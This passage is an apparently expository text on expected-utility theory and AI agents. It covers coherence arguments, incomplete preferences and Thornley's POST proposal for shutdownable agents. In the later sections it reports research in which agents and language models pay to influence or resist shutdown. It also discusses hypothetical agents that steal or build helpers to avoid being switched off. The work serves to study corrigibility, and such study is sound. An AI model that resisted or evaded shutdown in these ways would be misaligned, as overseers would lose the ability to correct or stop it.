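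No utilities for these two traces fit these preferences. If both have utility u, the coin has expected utility ½u + ½u = u. Independence leads to the same result without numbers. Mixing "Ann gets the pump" half and half with itself gives Ann the pump for certain, and mixing "Bo gets the pump" half and half with "Ann gets the pump" gives the coin. Since the two traces are equally good, the two mixtures must be equally good too.

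*Why MEU?*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, discusses a variant by the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat for her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so utilities for "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat" fail here as well. The chapter sees nothing irrational in the mother's preferences and blames the description of the outcomes, which leaves out fairness. If Ann gets the pump after a toss, Bo had a chance of getting it, and if the robot goes straight to her, he had none. Splitting each outcome in two makes room for the difference:

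| | Ann gets the pump | Bo gets the pump |
|---|---|---|
| After a toss | 1 | 1 |
| Without a toss | 0 | 0 |

Tossing the coin now scores 1, and going straight to either patient scores 0. The independence axiom still holds, because tossing the coin is no longer a mixture of the two outcomes without a toss.

For this to work with a robot, the trace has to include the coin toss, as it does if the robot tosses a coin during the run and logs the result. If the robot instead has a randomised policy that picks Ann or Bo with equal probability, an ordinary log contains only the action, so the trace is the same as if the robot had chosen that patient without randomising. If the designer tosses a coin before the run to decide which of two programs to install, the trace also omits the toss unless the record begins early enough to include it.

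Splitting outcomes creates a problem for calibration, which *Why MEU?* regards as a genuine drawback. The designer must consider lotteries between the new outcomes, such as an even chance of "Ann without a toss" and "Bo without a toss". If "without a toss" means that no chance process settled who got the pump, this lottery is contradictory, because it is itself a chance process, and the designer can hardly be expected to rank it. The problem shrinks if the trace records something more specific, such as whether the robot tossed a coin where both patients could see it. The lottery is then possible without a public toss, for instance when the robot is running one of two programs and nobody knows which. The designer may well think this lottery no fairer than simply giving the pump to Ann.

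Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed another solution in the 1960s, which attaches utilities to propositions. The proposition "Ann or Bo gets the pump without a toss" is consistent, and it behaves rather like a lottery between Ann getting the pump and Bo getting it. But preferences between propositions are even further from any choice a designer could make.

### What would have happened otherwise

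Some preferences depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to lose a patient whom the drug would have saved, although both patients die. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) enlarges the outcomes to fit such preferences. Each outcome contains the decision and the result that each available decision would have had. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes. A counterfactual utility may depend on the decision and all the potential outcomes, whereas a standard utility depends only on the decision, its actual result and the circumstances.

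In a puzzle that Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil published in 2025, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The utility is 1 if the player takes the 1/6 gun, survives, and would have died with the other. It is 0.5 if the player takes the 1/7 gun, survives, and would have died with the other, and 0 in all other cases. If the two guns' results are independent, the expected utility is 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, for the 1/6 gun and 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, for the 1/7 gun. Maximizing expected utility therefore means choosing the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that counterfactual utilities can lead to nonsensical recommendations and violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

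Koch and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a different case. A judge can release someone who is awaiting trial or set cash bail, and the good result is that the police don't rearrest the person. Release corresponds to the 1/6 gun and bail to the 1/7 gun. Bail leads to fewer rearrests overall, but it also causes some that would not otherwise have happened. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause a rearrest than to fail to prevent one might reasonably choose release. The strange advice about the guns therefore comes from a utility that hardly anyone would hold about guns, not from the axioms.

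Their main theorem applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to the larger set of outcomes. Preferences over lotteries on potential outcomes satisfy the four axioms exactly when a counterfactual utility represents them. The same preferences can violate the axioms over actual results. Suppose treatment A gives a health score of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B gives 1, 6 or 8, and C gives 3, 5 or 7, all independently. Someone who always picks the treatment more likely to score higher will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time with a 5/9 chance that the chosen treatment does better. If treatments are ranked only by their own scores, these choices form a cycle, which violates transitivity. With potential outcomes, choosing A when B was the alternative is a different item from choosing A when C was the alternative, so the cycle disappears. Koch and colleagues treat the Allais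 paradox, a famous violation of independence, in the same way.

One further axiom reduces counterfactual utilities to standard ones. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two cases with the same decision, circumstances and probabilities for the actual result, even if the other decisions would have led to different results.

Coherent preferences may still be impossible to act on. Nobody observes how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment, so data usually aren't enough to determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn called the whole approach "dangerously misguided" in 2023. Data are enough when the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. But if there are only two possible decisions, such a utility ranks the policies for any given population exactly as some standard utility does, so the counterfactual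 part never changes the choice. A robot's designer is better placed than a doctor, because a simulator can rerun the same morning with the same people in the loading bay and a different policy, although the result depends on how accurately the simulator models events that never took place.

### When a new distinction is legitimate

If a designer can remove every violation by splitting an outcome in two, the axioms no longer rule anything out. *Why MEU?* accepts that any pattern of behaviour fits the theory, since we can imagine someone whose basic desire is to behave that way. But it argues that many respectable scientific theories can be tested only together with background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win, and some of their moves would then count against the theory.

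The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991). On his view, we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Diamond's coin toss meets this condition, because someone who loses without having had a chance can complain of unfairness. The colour of the coin doesn't count as a difference unless there is some reason to care about it. Broome's test gives the axioms some content, but only for people who think that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. It excludes nothing for people who think, as David Hume is often read as thinking, that no basic preference is irrational.

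A designer also has a practical reason to add few new distinctions. Each one adds a number that the designer can set only by answering another question about odds. If the designer adds a distinction whenever two answers conflict, the designer can never use the answers to find a mistake. A distinction that the designer drew before the conflict, and that others can check in the log, deserves more trust than one invented to remove the conflict.

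### A utility function for every deterministic policy

If traces record every action, any deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns a trace utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy produces only traces with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum possible. This holds in every environment, whether the policy makes a robot twitch on the spot until its battery dies or deliver parcels.

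The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made an argument of this kind in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was arguing against the view that a capable AI system won't have preferences that others can exploit, so it will maximise expected utility, so it will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains "goal-directed" as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's premises as the claims that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

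Shah's critics mostly accept the logic. According to the comment, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, since the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. But Grace argues that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She and Shah could both be right, because there can be a tendency towards goal-directed behaviour without a logical guarantee of it.

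The theorem predicts goal-directed behaviour only when combined with something else, such as a fact about how people train AI systems or a restriction on the utility function. For example, if utility depends only on where the parcels end up, twitching is optimal only when no other behaviour would leave them in better places.

The construction should trouble a designer much less than someone trying to predict what an AI system will do, because a predictive theory has to rule something out. A designer wants a language that can express whatever they prefer, so it is an advantage that utilities on traces can make any deterministic policy come out best. Still, the utility of 1s and 0s is a poor statement of what anyone wants. The designer must already know the policy to write it down. It also treats all departures from the policy alike, so a delivery robot that pauses for one step too long scores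 as badly as one that injures someone. Hardly any designer is indifferent between all such departures, so these numbers are rarely a designer's VNM utility.

### The limit for randomised policies

The construction doesn't extend to randomised policies. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch or rest, a utility that gives every trace the same number makes its policy optimal, but only in a tie with every other policy. No utility on traces makes a randomised policy strictly better than every deterministic one, provided that the environment has finitely many observations and actions, runs have a fixed length, and policies can use the entire past. Shah's first premise is therefore true of randomised behaviour only if a policy that ties for best counts as optimal.

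In the proof, the agent makes all its random choices before the run. Let π be a randomised policy. For each past it could face, the agent independently draws an action with the probabilities that π gives. The resulting table, with one action for each past, is a deterministic policy d, and w(d) is the probability of drawing it. The agent then follows the table.

Using a table doesn't change the lottery over traces. For any trace h, let E(h) be the product of the environment's probabilities along it. If d agrees with every action in h, it produces h with probability E(h), and otherwise it never produces h. Each action in h follows a different past, so the draws are independent, and the probability of drawing a table that agrees with h is

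π(a₁ | o₁) · π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

Multiplying this by E(h) gives the probability of h under π itself. The lottery that π produces is therefore a mixture of the lotteries that the deterministic policies produce, with weights w(d). Expected utility is linear in mixtures, so

EU(π) = Σ w(d) EU(d).

The weights add up to one, so the right-hand side is an average, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. At least one deterministic policy therefore does as well as π or better. If π is optimal, so is every deterministic policy with a positive weight.

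In the oxygen pump case, a robot that picks a patient at random is an even mixture of one that goes to Ann and one that goes to Bo, so its expected utility is the average of theirs and can't exceed both. A designer who wants fairness can instead have the robot toss a coin, log the result and act on it. This policy is deterministic because the coin is part of the environment, and it can be strictly best if the trace includes the toss. Using prospects would avoid the limit on randomised policies only if a randomised policy counted as a separate item with its own utility. Pitis treats randomised policies as lotteries, so his utilities are linear in them too.

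The proof fails for an agent without memory. Suppose a robot comes to two junctions that look identical, and has to turn left at the first and right at the second. If it can't remember whether it has already passed one, any fixed rule makes it turn the same way twice and fail. Tossing a coin at each junction succeeds one time in four. A single table can't reproduce those tosses, because it has only one entry for both junctions.

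The environment must also stay the same when the policy changes. This condition fails if a burglar has studied a security robot's program, because the burglar's behaviour then depends on the program as well as on what has happened during the night. The burglar can slip past a fixed patrol, so randomising the patrol helps. Some training methods reward randomising for its own sake, even when the agent has a full memory and the environment is fixed, and no utility on traces can represent that preference.

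## Whether every pair of traces can be compared

Completeness requires the designer, for every pair of lotteries over traces, to prefer one or judge them equally good. This is easy enough for the delivery robot's four traces, but harder when traces differ in things that people rarely trade against each other. If a new version of the robot saved ten minutes by filming everyone it passed and learning where they walk, a designer might favour neither version.

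### Indifference and gaps

The designer may find the two versions equally good, or may have no way to weigh minutes against privacy. A small improvement to one version distinguishes these cases. Suppose the filming robot now saves eleven minutes instead of ten. If the two versions were equally good before, the designer must now prefer the filming robot, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. If the designer still favours neither, the versions were not equally good, and the designer's preferences are incomplete.

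The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that such gaps are common. Someone might sometimes choose pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, and vary in the same way between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utilities fit these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chocolate chips would need a higher utility than plain mint.

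Gaps can matter even though the designer has to ship one version of the robot. A single choice shows only what the designer picked that day. If they would pick differently next week, or would pick just as erratically after the eleventh minute, the choice is weak evidence of how they rank the two. Some gaps close after an hour's thought. Until a gap closes, a designer who writes down a single utility function is claiming to have made a comparison they haven't made.

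### A set of utilities

The economist Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and in 1962 he showed that a weaker form of utility representation is possible without it. If there are finitely many traces, and the designer's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity, then some utility u gives L a higher expected value than M whenever the designer prefers L, and the same expected value whenever the designer is indifferent. But a higher expected value for L does not imply that the designer prefers L, because the designer may not rank the two at all.

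Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok restored the other direction in 2004 by using a set of utilities, U, in place of one:

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(h) u(h) ≥ Σ M(h) u(h) for every u in U.

Their theorem requires transitivity, independence and a different continuity axiom, under which a preference that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. The earlier continuity axiom doesn't work here because it requires some mixture of L and N to be exactly as good as M. When two utilities disagree, a mixture with the same expected utility as M under one usually has a different expected utility from M under the other.

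Suppose the delivery robot's designer can't say exactly how much risk of injury a punctual delivery is worth, but is sure that one in 2,000 is the least they would accept and one in 500 the most. Two utilities express those limits:

| | Strict utility | Lenient utility |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 0.9995 | 0.998 |
| Depot | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| Injury | 0 | 0 |
| Fast policy | 0.999 | 0.999 |
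| Careful policy | 0.9995 | 0.998 |
| Idle policy | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Both utilities rank the idle policy last, so the designer can reject it. They disagree about the fast and careful policies, so the designer has no preference between those two. A slightly better careful policy, which arrives on time one day in ten, scores 0.99955 and 0.9982. It beats the original careful policy on both utilities but still doesn't beat the fast one on the lenient utility, so the fast and careful policies are incomparable rather than equally good. Both utilities would favour the improved policy over the fast one if it arrived on time more than half the time. Between the original two, both would favour the fast policy if its risk of injury fell below 0.0005, and the careful policy if that risk rose above 0.002.

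Averaging the two columns gives one utility of the kind Aumann described. A late delivery is then worth 0.99875, and the fast policy ranks higher. The average matches the designer's real preferences but adds one they don't have. Giving the strict utility more than two-thirds of the weight would rank the careful policy higher instead. A designer who keeps both columns knows that the choice between the policies is still open, and can settle it by some other rule or ask someone else. An agent given only the average would send the robot through the loading bay as though the designer had made that choice.

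### The money pump

Philosophers usually defend transitivity by arguing that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) examines whether such arguments can support all of expected utility theory. He considers people who pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices they would face.

Suppose a designer prefers control program A to B, B to C, and C to A, and has A installed. A supplier announces three offers. First, the designer can pay a small fee to end the talks and keep A. If the designer declines, the supplier offers to replace A with B for free and end the talks. If the designer declines again, the supplier offers to replace A with C for free.

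The designer reasons backwards. At the last offer they would swap A for C, since they prefer C. They would therefore accept B at the second offer, to avoid ending up with C. That makes it worth paying the fee at the first offer, to avoid ending up with B. So the designer pays to keep A, although refusing all three offers would have kept it for nothing. The argument has four premises:

1. If the designer prefers A to B, they still prefer A after paying a small enough fee.
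2. The designer knows which offers are coming and predicts their own later choices correctly.
3. At each offer, the designer compares only what they can still get, whatever they have turned down before.
4. It is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free.

Even if all four are true, they rule out only cycles of strict preference. A designer who finds A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but prefers A to C, violates transitivity without such a cycle. Ruling out these preferences requires a further argument.

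A similar sequence of swaps can exploit a gap in a designer's preferences. Suppose the designer with two utilities starts with the careful policy that arrives on time one day in ten. They have no preference between this policy and the fast one, so they may accept a swap. They also have no preference between the fast policy and the plain careful one, so they may swap again and end up with a policy that is worse than their first on both utilities. Given the premises, the designer with cyclic preferences had to pay the fee, but this designer could refuse the swaps.

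One reply to both pumps is to reject the third premise. A person can make a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. The first designer can plan to refuse all three offers, and the second can plan to refuse anything worse than what they have already given up. Critics of resolute choice say that it is irrational for a preference to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to an engineer, who needs to know only whether a machine can stick to a plan. That seems right about machines, but it doesn't settle whether resolute choice is rational for people. The reply also tends to obscure the fact that the first designer must turn down C at the last offer, even though they prefer it to A.

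### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety, including Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued that a capable AI system would notice that it could lose in such ways and repair its preferences until it had a utility function. Such arguments often rely on "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent without a utility function risks following a strategy worse than another it could have followed.

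Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denied that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies nothing about losses for people who break its axioms. Money-pump arguments do imply losses, but they depend on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions aren't theorems. Thornley thinks one assumption behind the money pump for incomplete preferences is probably false.

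Some critics objected only to the title, because the established theorems are plainly about coherence. Others argued that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can use a series of swaps to leave it with whichever good he chooses. This is a real challenge, but it succeeds only against agents that ignore which goods they held before. Grace's more modest claim that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a theorem about every agent.

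A result with the right form might still hold in a narrower setting. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes a world without chance events and considers only values over the state at some final time. The restriction to final states matters because every deterministic policy maximises some utility function over whole traces.

### A specification written once

A designer who writes one specification and never revises it cannot be harmed by a sequence of offers. Cyclic preferences still harm them, because whichever of the three programs they choose, they prefer another that they could have chosen. Gaps in their preferences are less damaging, because if there are finitely many options and no cycles, at least one option is not worse than any other, and the designer can choose it.

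Few specifications stay fixed, though. A company might ship the improved careful policy in January, replace it with the fast one in April, and replace that with the plain careful policy in July, all because nobody objects to either change. It then has a worse policy than it started with, as in a money pump, even though no supplier was involved. The company can prevent this through resolute choice, using its version history to compare each new version with every discarded version as well as the current one.

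The robot may also meet offers during a run. If the trace records the offers and the fees, the designer can compare whole policies, including one that refuses everything, and choose between the lotteries they produce. The supplier then gains nothing, provided the robot carries out the chosen policy. A robot that instead consults a table of pairwise preferences at every step, with no memory of earlier steps, satisfies the third premise and can lose money exactly as the pump predicts. (A related argument about plans and later choices bears on independence.)

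### When the designer is a team

A team can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose three people must rank three traces: the parcel arrives late but intact, it arrives on time but damaged, or it comes back to the depot intact. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Late | Damaged | Returned |
| Scheduling | Damaged | Returned | Late |
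| Insurance | Returned | Late | Damaged |

Customer service and insurance prefer late to damaged. Customer service and scheduling prefer damaged to returned, and scheduling and insurance prefer returned to late. Every pair has a two-to-one majority, and the majorities form a cycle. If the team votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining trace, the trace left out of the first vote wins. The chair can therefore get any result by choosing which pair to vote on first.

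The team could instead rank one lottery above another only when nobody disagrees. If each member has a VNM utility, this is Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's rule with one utility for each member. It produces no cycles, but it leaves two lotteries unranked whenever members disagree about them, and here they disagree about every pair of traces.

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem about teams that want a single utility. It has three premises. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the team's preferences satisfy them too, and the team is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The team's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

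U(h) = w₁u₁(h) + w₂u₂(h) + … + wₙuₙ(h) + b.

By the third premise, the members' expected utilities for a lottery determine the team's. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utilities, and the team's, in the same proportions. The rule that takes the members' expected utilities to the team's must preserve these averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The premises so far allow zero or negative weights. To guarantee positive weights, the team must also prefer one lottery to another whenever no member thinks it worse and at least one thinks it better.

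Suppose the members' utilities are as follows:

| | Late | Damaged | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Insurance | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, late ranks first, although a majority prefers returned to late. Doubling scheduling's weight changes the totals to 1.8, 2.6 and 2, so damaged ranks first. The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling scheduling's utilities leaves that member's preferences unchanged but affects the totals in the same way as doubling its weight, so "equal" weights have no meaning until the team decides how to compare the members' scales.

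The second premise is the hardest for a group to accept, and Diamond's fair-coin example was an objection to it. The members must also agree on the probabilities. Harsanyi's lotteries have known odds, but a team that disagrees about how often people step out in the loading bay can't agree on which lottery the fast policy produces. The members may then all support the same policy because of conflicting mistakes about the odds.

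### Building a gap into the machine

Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. These preferences belong to the agent, and he defines them by its behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

The proposal relies on the difference between ties and gaps. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) and by Thornley (2024) imply that agents with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when shutdown comes. If such an agent finds a short trace and a long one equally good, even a slight improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with a gap between the two traces can still lack a preference after the improvement. Thornley therefore wants agents to satisfy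 Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trace's length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of traces of the same length but none between traces of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes.

POST alone would not be enough, because an agent that chose randomly between long and short traces might also choose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent gives every possible length some probability, whatever it does. Its real choices are then between what he calls same-length lotteries, which give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ greatly. His argument about those choices has three steps:

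1. Given three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, a POST agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. An agent with no preference between several results won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who likes every flavour on an ice cream shop's wheel equally well won't bribe the owner to bias the spin.
3. It follows that the agent won't pay to change the probabilities of different lengths. Between two same-length lotteries, it always chooses the one that is better given some length and at least as good given every other. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

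His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip, then either stops (probability 0.9) or makes two more (probability 0.1). If it resists, it spends the first step resisting and makes nothing, but then has a 0.9 chance of making two. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an agent that maximised the expected number would resist. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each trace length. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip rather than none on the short trace, and three rather than two on the long trace, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

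To extend this to choices between many options, Thornley assumes that the agent never picks an option it likes less than another available one. He also assumes that resisting shutdown uses resources the agent could have put toward its goals. He thinks this is almost always true, but it fails if, for instance, the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

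Neutrality doesn't settle whether to give up a dollar now for three dollars later, since the first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem separately to each length. If the agent's preferences between lotteries over traces of length l meet the four axioms, they have a utility uₗ. With transitivity, a weak form of independence and a way of matching the scales of different lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

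Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is the lottery X given that shutdown comes after l steps. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent omits those probabilities, so it behaves like someone convinced that nothing they do can affect when they die. It can still invest for the future.

A set of utilities in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's sense wouldn't guarantee this result. Take the set of all utilities that match the paperclip agent's preferences within each trace length, with no restriction on how they weigh one length against another. Some of these utilities rank allowing shutdown higher and others rank resisting higher, so the agent would have no preference and might resist. The second step of Thornley's argument rules this out, but the resulting agent violates independence as well as completeness. Suppose lottery X gives a short trace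 with one paperclip with probability 0.8, or a long trace with one and then five with probability 0.2. Lottery Y gives a short trace with one paperclip with probability 0.2, or a long trace with none and then five with probability 0.8. The agent prefers X because the lotteries are equally good given a short trace, and X gives six paperclips rather than five given a long one. If each lottery is mixed half and half with a long trace that yields one paperclip in total, the mixture with X averages about 1.83 paperclips given a long trace and the mixture with Y about 2.78. The preference reverses, so no VNM utility on traces can represent this agent.

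### Training for neutrality

A utility on traces can't make a randomised policy strictly best for an agent that remembers its past. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that avoids this limit by having the agent play the same small world many times with no memory of earlier plays. The agent gets less reward for repeating a trace length. In the paper's experiments, simple agents in a grid of squares learned to choose randomly between lengths and to pursue goals effectively within each.

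Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried it on neural networks. An agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, it can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. In the ith play, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier plays in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long trace in its first two plays, the best long trace in the third play earns 0.9 and the best short one earns about 1.11. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the larger coin. Since the agent can't remember which lengths it chose earlier, it does best by randomising.

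The team trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids whose designs they had not met. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over lengths, and is 1 for an even split between two. The figures are averages over five training runs:

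| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75, so these agents were still some way from an even split. The higher usefulness surprised the team. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids, and the team suspects that randomness kept the others from memorising those grids.

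In an early test, the rate at which a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%. This result is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to answer at random would score about the same. A later post, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, reported a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team trained the models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad short trace and a good and a bad long one. The crucial test used 500 prompts of a different kind, in which the model could give up some score to make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for any given length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

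| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long trace | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

General randomness can't explain these results, because it would have moved both models' probabilities of giving up score to influence shutdown toward one half. Qwen's fell past one half, and Llama's started below one half and moved further away. But neutrality requires a probability of zero, and rates of 23% or 30% are far from that. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so left the score unchanged, or even improved it at every length. It may have learned to avoid options that influence shutdown instead of learning to ignore length.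 Both models were answering written questions, and neither faced a real shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that POST makes agents much less useful. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect far more coins, the trained agent still presses it only half the time, and the loss grows without limit as the extra coins become more valuable. The measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

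Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. In reply to a version of the tax case, Thornley says the reasoning fails only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run. This answers the charge of bad reasoning but not the complaint about what the user loses, since the user may well prefer the longer run.

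In Thornley's own example of this drawback, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Working gives it a 99% chance of still running, and stealing gives it 1%. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, yet the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more at each trace length. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. That helps only if the first mistake does no irreparable harm.

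Neutrality also leaves an agent some ways to avoid shutdown. The agent may prefer to build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if good news arrives, because this improves the average outcome of the longer runs. It may also create other agents that lack its neutrality. Thornley expects both to take a lot of resources, and expects a neutral agent not to use more resources to hide them, so people would probably notice. In a later post, the team concedes that POST alone guarantees nothing about new agents.

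Thorstad also doubts that agents need this treatment. Thornley's 2024 theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with its shutdown button, not about whether it has interfered. An agent that respected people's wishes would care about interfering once someone had asked it to stop, and might take the request as evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. Thornley intends POST for agents in which training has failed to produce that respect, as a third line of defence after full alignment and a trained aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether POST is worth its drawbacks depends on how often the first two defences fail, and on whether POST is easier to instil reliably than they are. Cullen and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

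## Independence, attitudes to risk and constraints

Thornley's neutral agent violates independence as a side effect of having no preference about when it is shut down. People more often violate it because they dislike risk. According to Bowling and colleagues, economists were at first sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result because they thought independence was an unlikely axiom. Several objectives that engineers give to AI systems also violate independence.

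### A fixed rate of exchange

Independence allowed the delivery robot's designer to replace a late delivery, inside any lottery, with a 0.9995 chance of an on-time delivery and a 0.0005 chance of an injury. For example, a 10% chance of lateness is worth the same as a 9.995% chance of punctuality plus a 0.005% chance of injury, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. Because the same substitution works in every lottery, a lottery's score is the sum of each trace's probability times a fixed number, which is what it means for expected utility to be linear in the probabilities.

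With three traces, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the traces. If lotteries L and M are equally good, independence implies that mixing both with M gives equally good lotteries, so every lottery on the line between L and M is as good as M. Equally good lotteries therefore lie on straight lines. Mixing every lottery with a third lottery N shrinks the triangle towards N and copies these lines at the same slope, so the lines are also parallel. They would be curved under a rule that squared the probabilities.

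The economist Paul Samuelson wrote that combining two prizes with the same third prize should have no "contaminating" effects on their order. His 1952 version of the independence axiom appears in Lotito's review, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A designer might disagree. In a quiet building, they choose the careful policy over the fast one because they won't accept a one in a thousand risk of injury when they could have none. In another building, a badly driven forklift injures someone on 10% of mornings before the robot sets off. The chance of injury is now 10% with the careful policy and 10.09% with the fast one, with the parcel on time in nearly all other cases. The designer may feel that these risks are hardly different and choose the fast policy. Switching policies in this way violates independence, because the forklift adds the same bad result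 with the same probability to both options.

### An Allais pair

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case of this kind in 1953. In the version given in *Why MEU?*, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet | Red (0.80) | Green (0.19) | Blue (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
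| C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Offered A or B, many people take B, since they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Offered C or D, the same people take the certain £1000. If utilities fitted these choices, preferring C to D would mean

u(£1000) > 0.8u(£1000) + 0.19u(£1200) + 0.01u(£0),

and subtracting 0.8u(£1000) from both sides would leave

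0.2u(£1000) > 0.19u(£1200) + 0.01u(£0).

Preferring B to A would mean

0.19u(£1200) + 0.81u(£0) > 0.2u(£1000) + 0.8u(£0),

and subtracting 0.8u(£0) would leave the same inequality the other way round. No utilities can satisfy both. A red ball pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so independence requires people to ignore the red column. Without it, the two choices are identical.

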